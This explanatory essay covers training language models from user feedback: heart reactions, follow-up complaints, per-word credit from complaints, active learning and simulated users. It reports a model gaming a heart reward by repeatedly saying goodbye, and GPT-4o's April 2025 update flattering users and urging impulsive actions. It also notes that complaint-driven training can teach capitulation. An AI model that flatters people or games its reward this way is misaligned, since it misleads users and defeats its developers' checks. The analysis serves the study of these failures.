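The model got some of these hearts by saying goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The trained model began to end conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row. According to the paper's introduction, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the paper later reports a 16% drop in helpfulness and a decline in safety.

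A follow-up message contains more information than a heart reaction because the user can explain what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

In their method, a model rewrites its answer using the user's feedback. The rewrite and the original then form a pair for DPO, the training method also used for Self-Rewarding models. The model also receives a summary of the user's earlier preferences, so it can learn that one person wants short answers and another wants detail.

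The researchers applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and had an OpenAI model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The trained model won 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5%. A version that rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so the users' comments added about six points and the rest of the procedure produced most of the gain.

Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time. The test didn't include the version without feedback, so it can't show how much the comments contributed to this preference.

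The comments also needed filtering. Without a reward model to discard poor examples, the gain in the machine-judged test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Some users had given contradictory or harmful feedback. The experiment also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training conversations with Llama's, so users' complaints didn't always apply to the answer the model was learning to correct. Feedback on a model's own answers might work better.

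*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to apply a complaint to individual words. For each word $y_i$ in an answer to request $x$, the model compares how probable the word is with and without the user's follow-up $o$:

$$\log \pi(y_i|x,o,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i|x,y_{<i})$$

Suppose someone asks for a plain yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains. The word "yes" is still a good choice after the complaint, but the words that follow it are not. If the complaint lowers the probability of one of those words from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in future. Scoring each word separately avoids penalizing the whole answer equally. But if the user complains about a correct answer, the same calculation could teach the model to give in.

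### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. OpenAI published this early assessment within days and did not report an experiment that removed the ratings but kept the other changes.

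OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The trial with users was also a weak check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. A model that gets better ratings by flattering people would do well in both training and the trial.

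OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April, it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over a behaviour problem even if users' ratings were good.

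### Getting more from fewer readers

Nobody yet has an easy way to measure what users will value later. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to users returning. A 10-point rise in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. That is a correlation, and the team warns that long-term outcomes such as returning are much harder to predict from individual replies. A user may read dozens of replies before deciding whether to come back, and we can't tell from that decision which ones mattered. AlphaGo Zero had a similar problem because it got only one result per game, but it had millions of games to learn from.

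Reading also takes time. The story training in *Aligning Autoresearch* used 2,290 prompts, each with 2,500 words of earlier text as context and 16 continuations of about 300 words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 1,160 hours to read everything once. A new round of training would produce new drafts to read, and the readers' expectations may change as they see more of the model's work.

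Developers can reduce this work by asking people only about the most informative pairs, an approach called active learning. If a reward model predicts with 95% confidence which draft a reader will choose, the reader's answer will usually add little. A prediction close to 50% can mean either that the model lacks information, in which case an answer would help, or that readers are divided. Training several reward models helps to distinguish these cases. If they all predict an even split, another answer may add little, but if some predict 90% and others 10%, a few answers can show which of them are wrong. PIVOT-KG applied a similar idea to choosing which policy updates to test in a driving simulator.

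When readers disagree, a developer can train the model to adapt to each of them instead of seeking one best answer. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred short ones. A single reward that favours length would please the larger group but give the smaller group answers they like less.

Simulated readers would be much faster than real ones. Li and colleagues built 1,000 user profiles from the histories of 189 software developers and used them to create practice conversations for a coding model. Replacing these profiles with one fixed description lowered the model's average test score from 34.0 to 32.0. Replacing the software tests that screened the practice tasks with a machine judge lowered the score to 25.0. The software tests mattered more than the realistic profiles, and essays have no equivalent exact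 check.

Active learning also won't select flattery for people to check if all the reward models confidently give it high scores. Developers therefore need to have people check some randomly chosen answers too, and to ask some of those people again after a week or a month, when they have had time to find out whether the advice was good.
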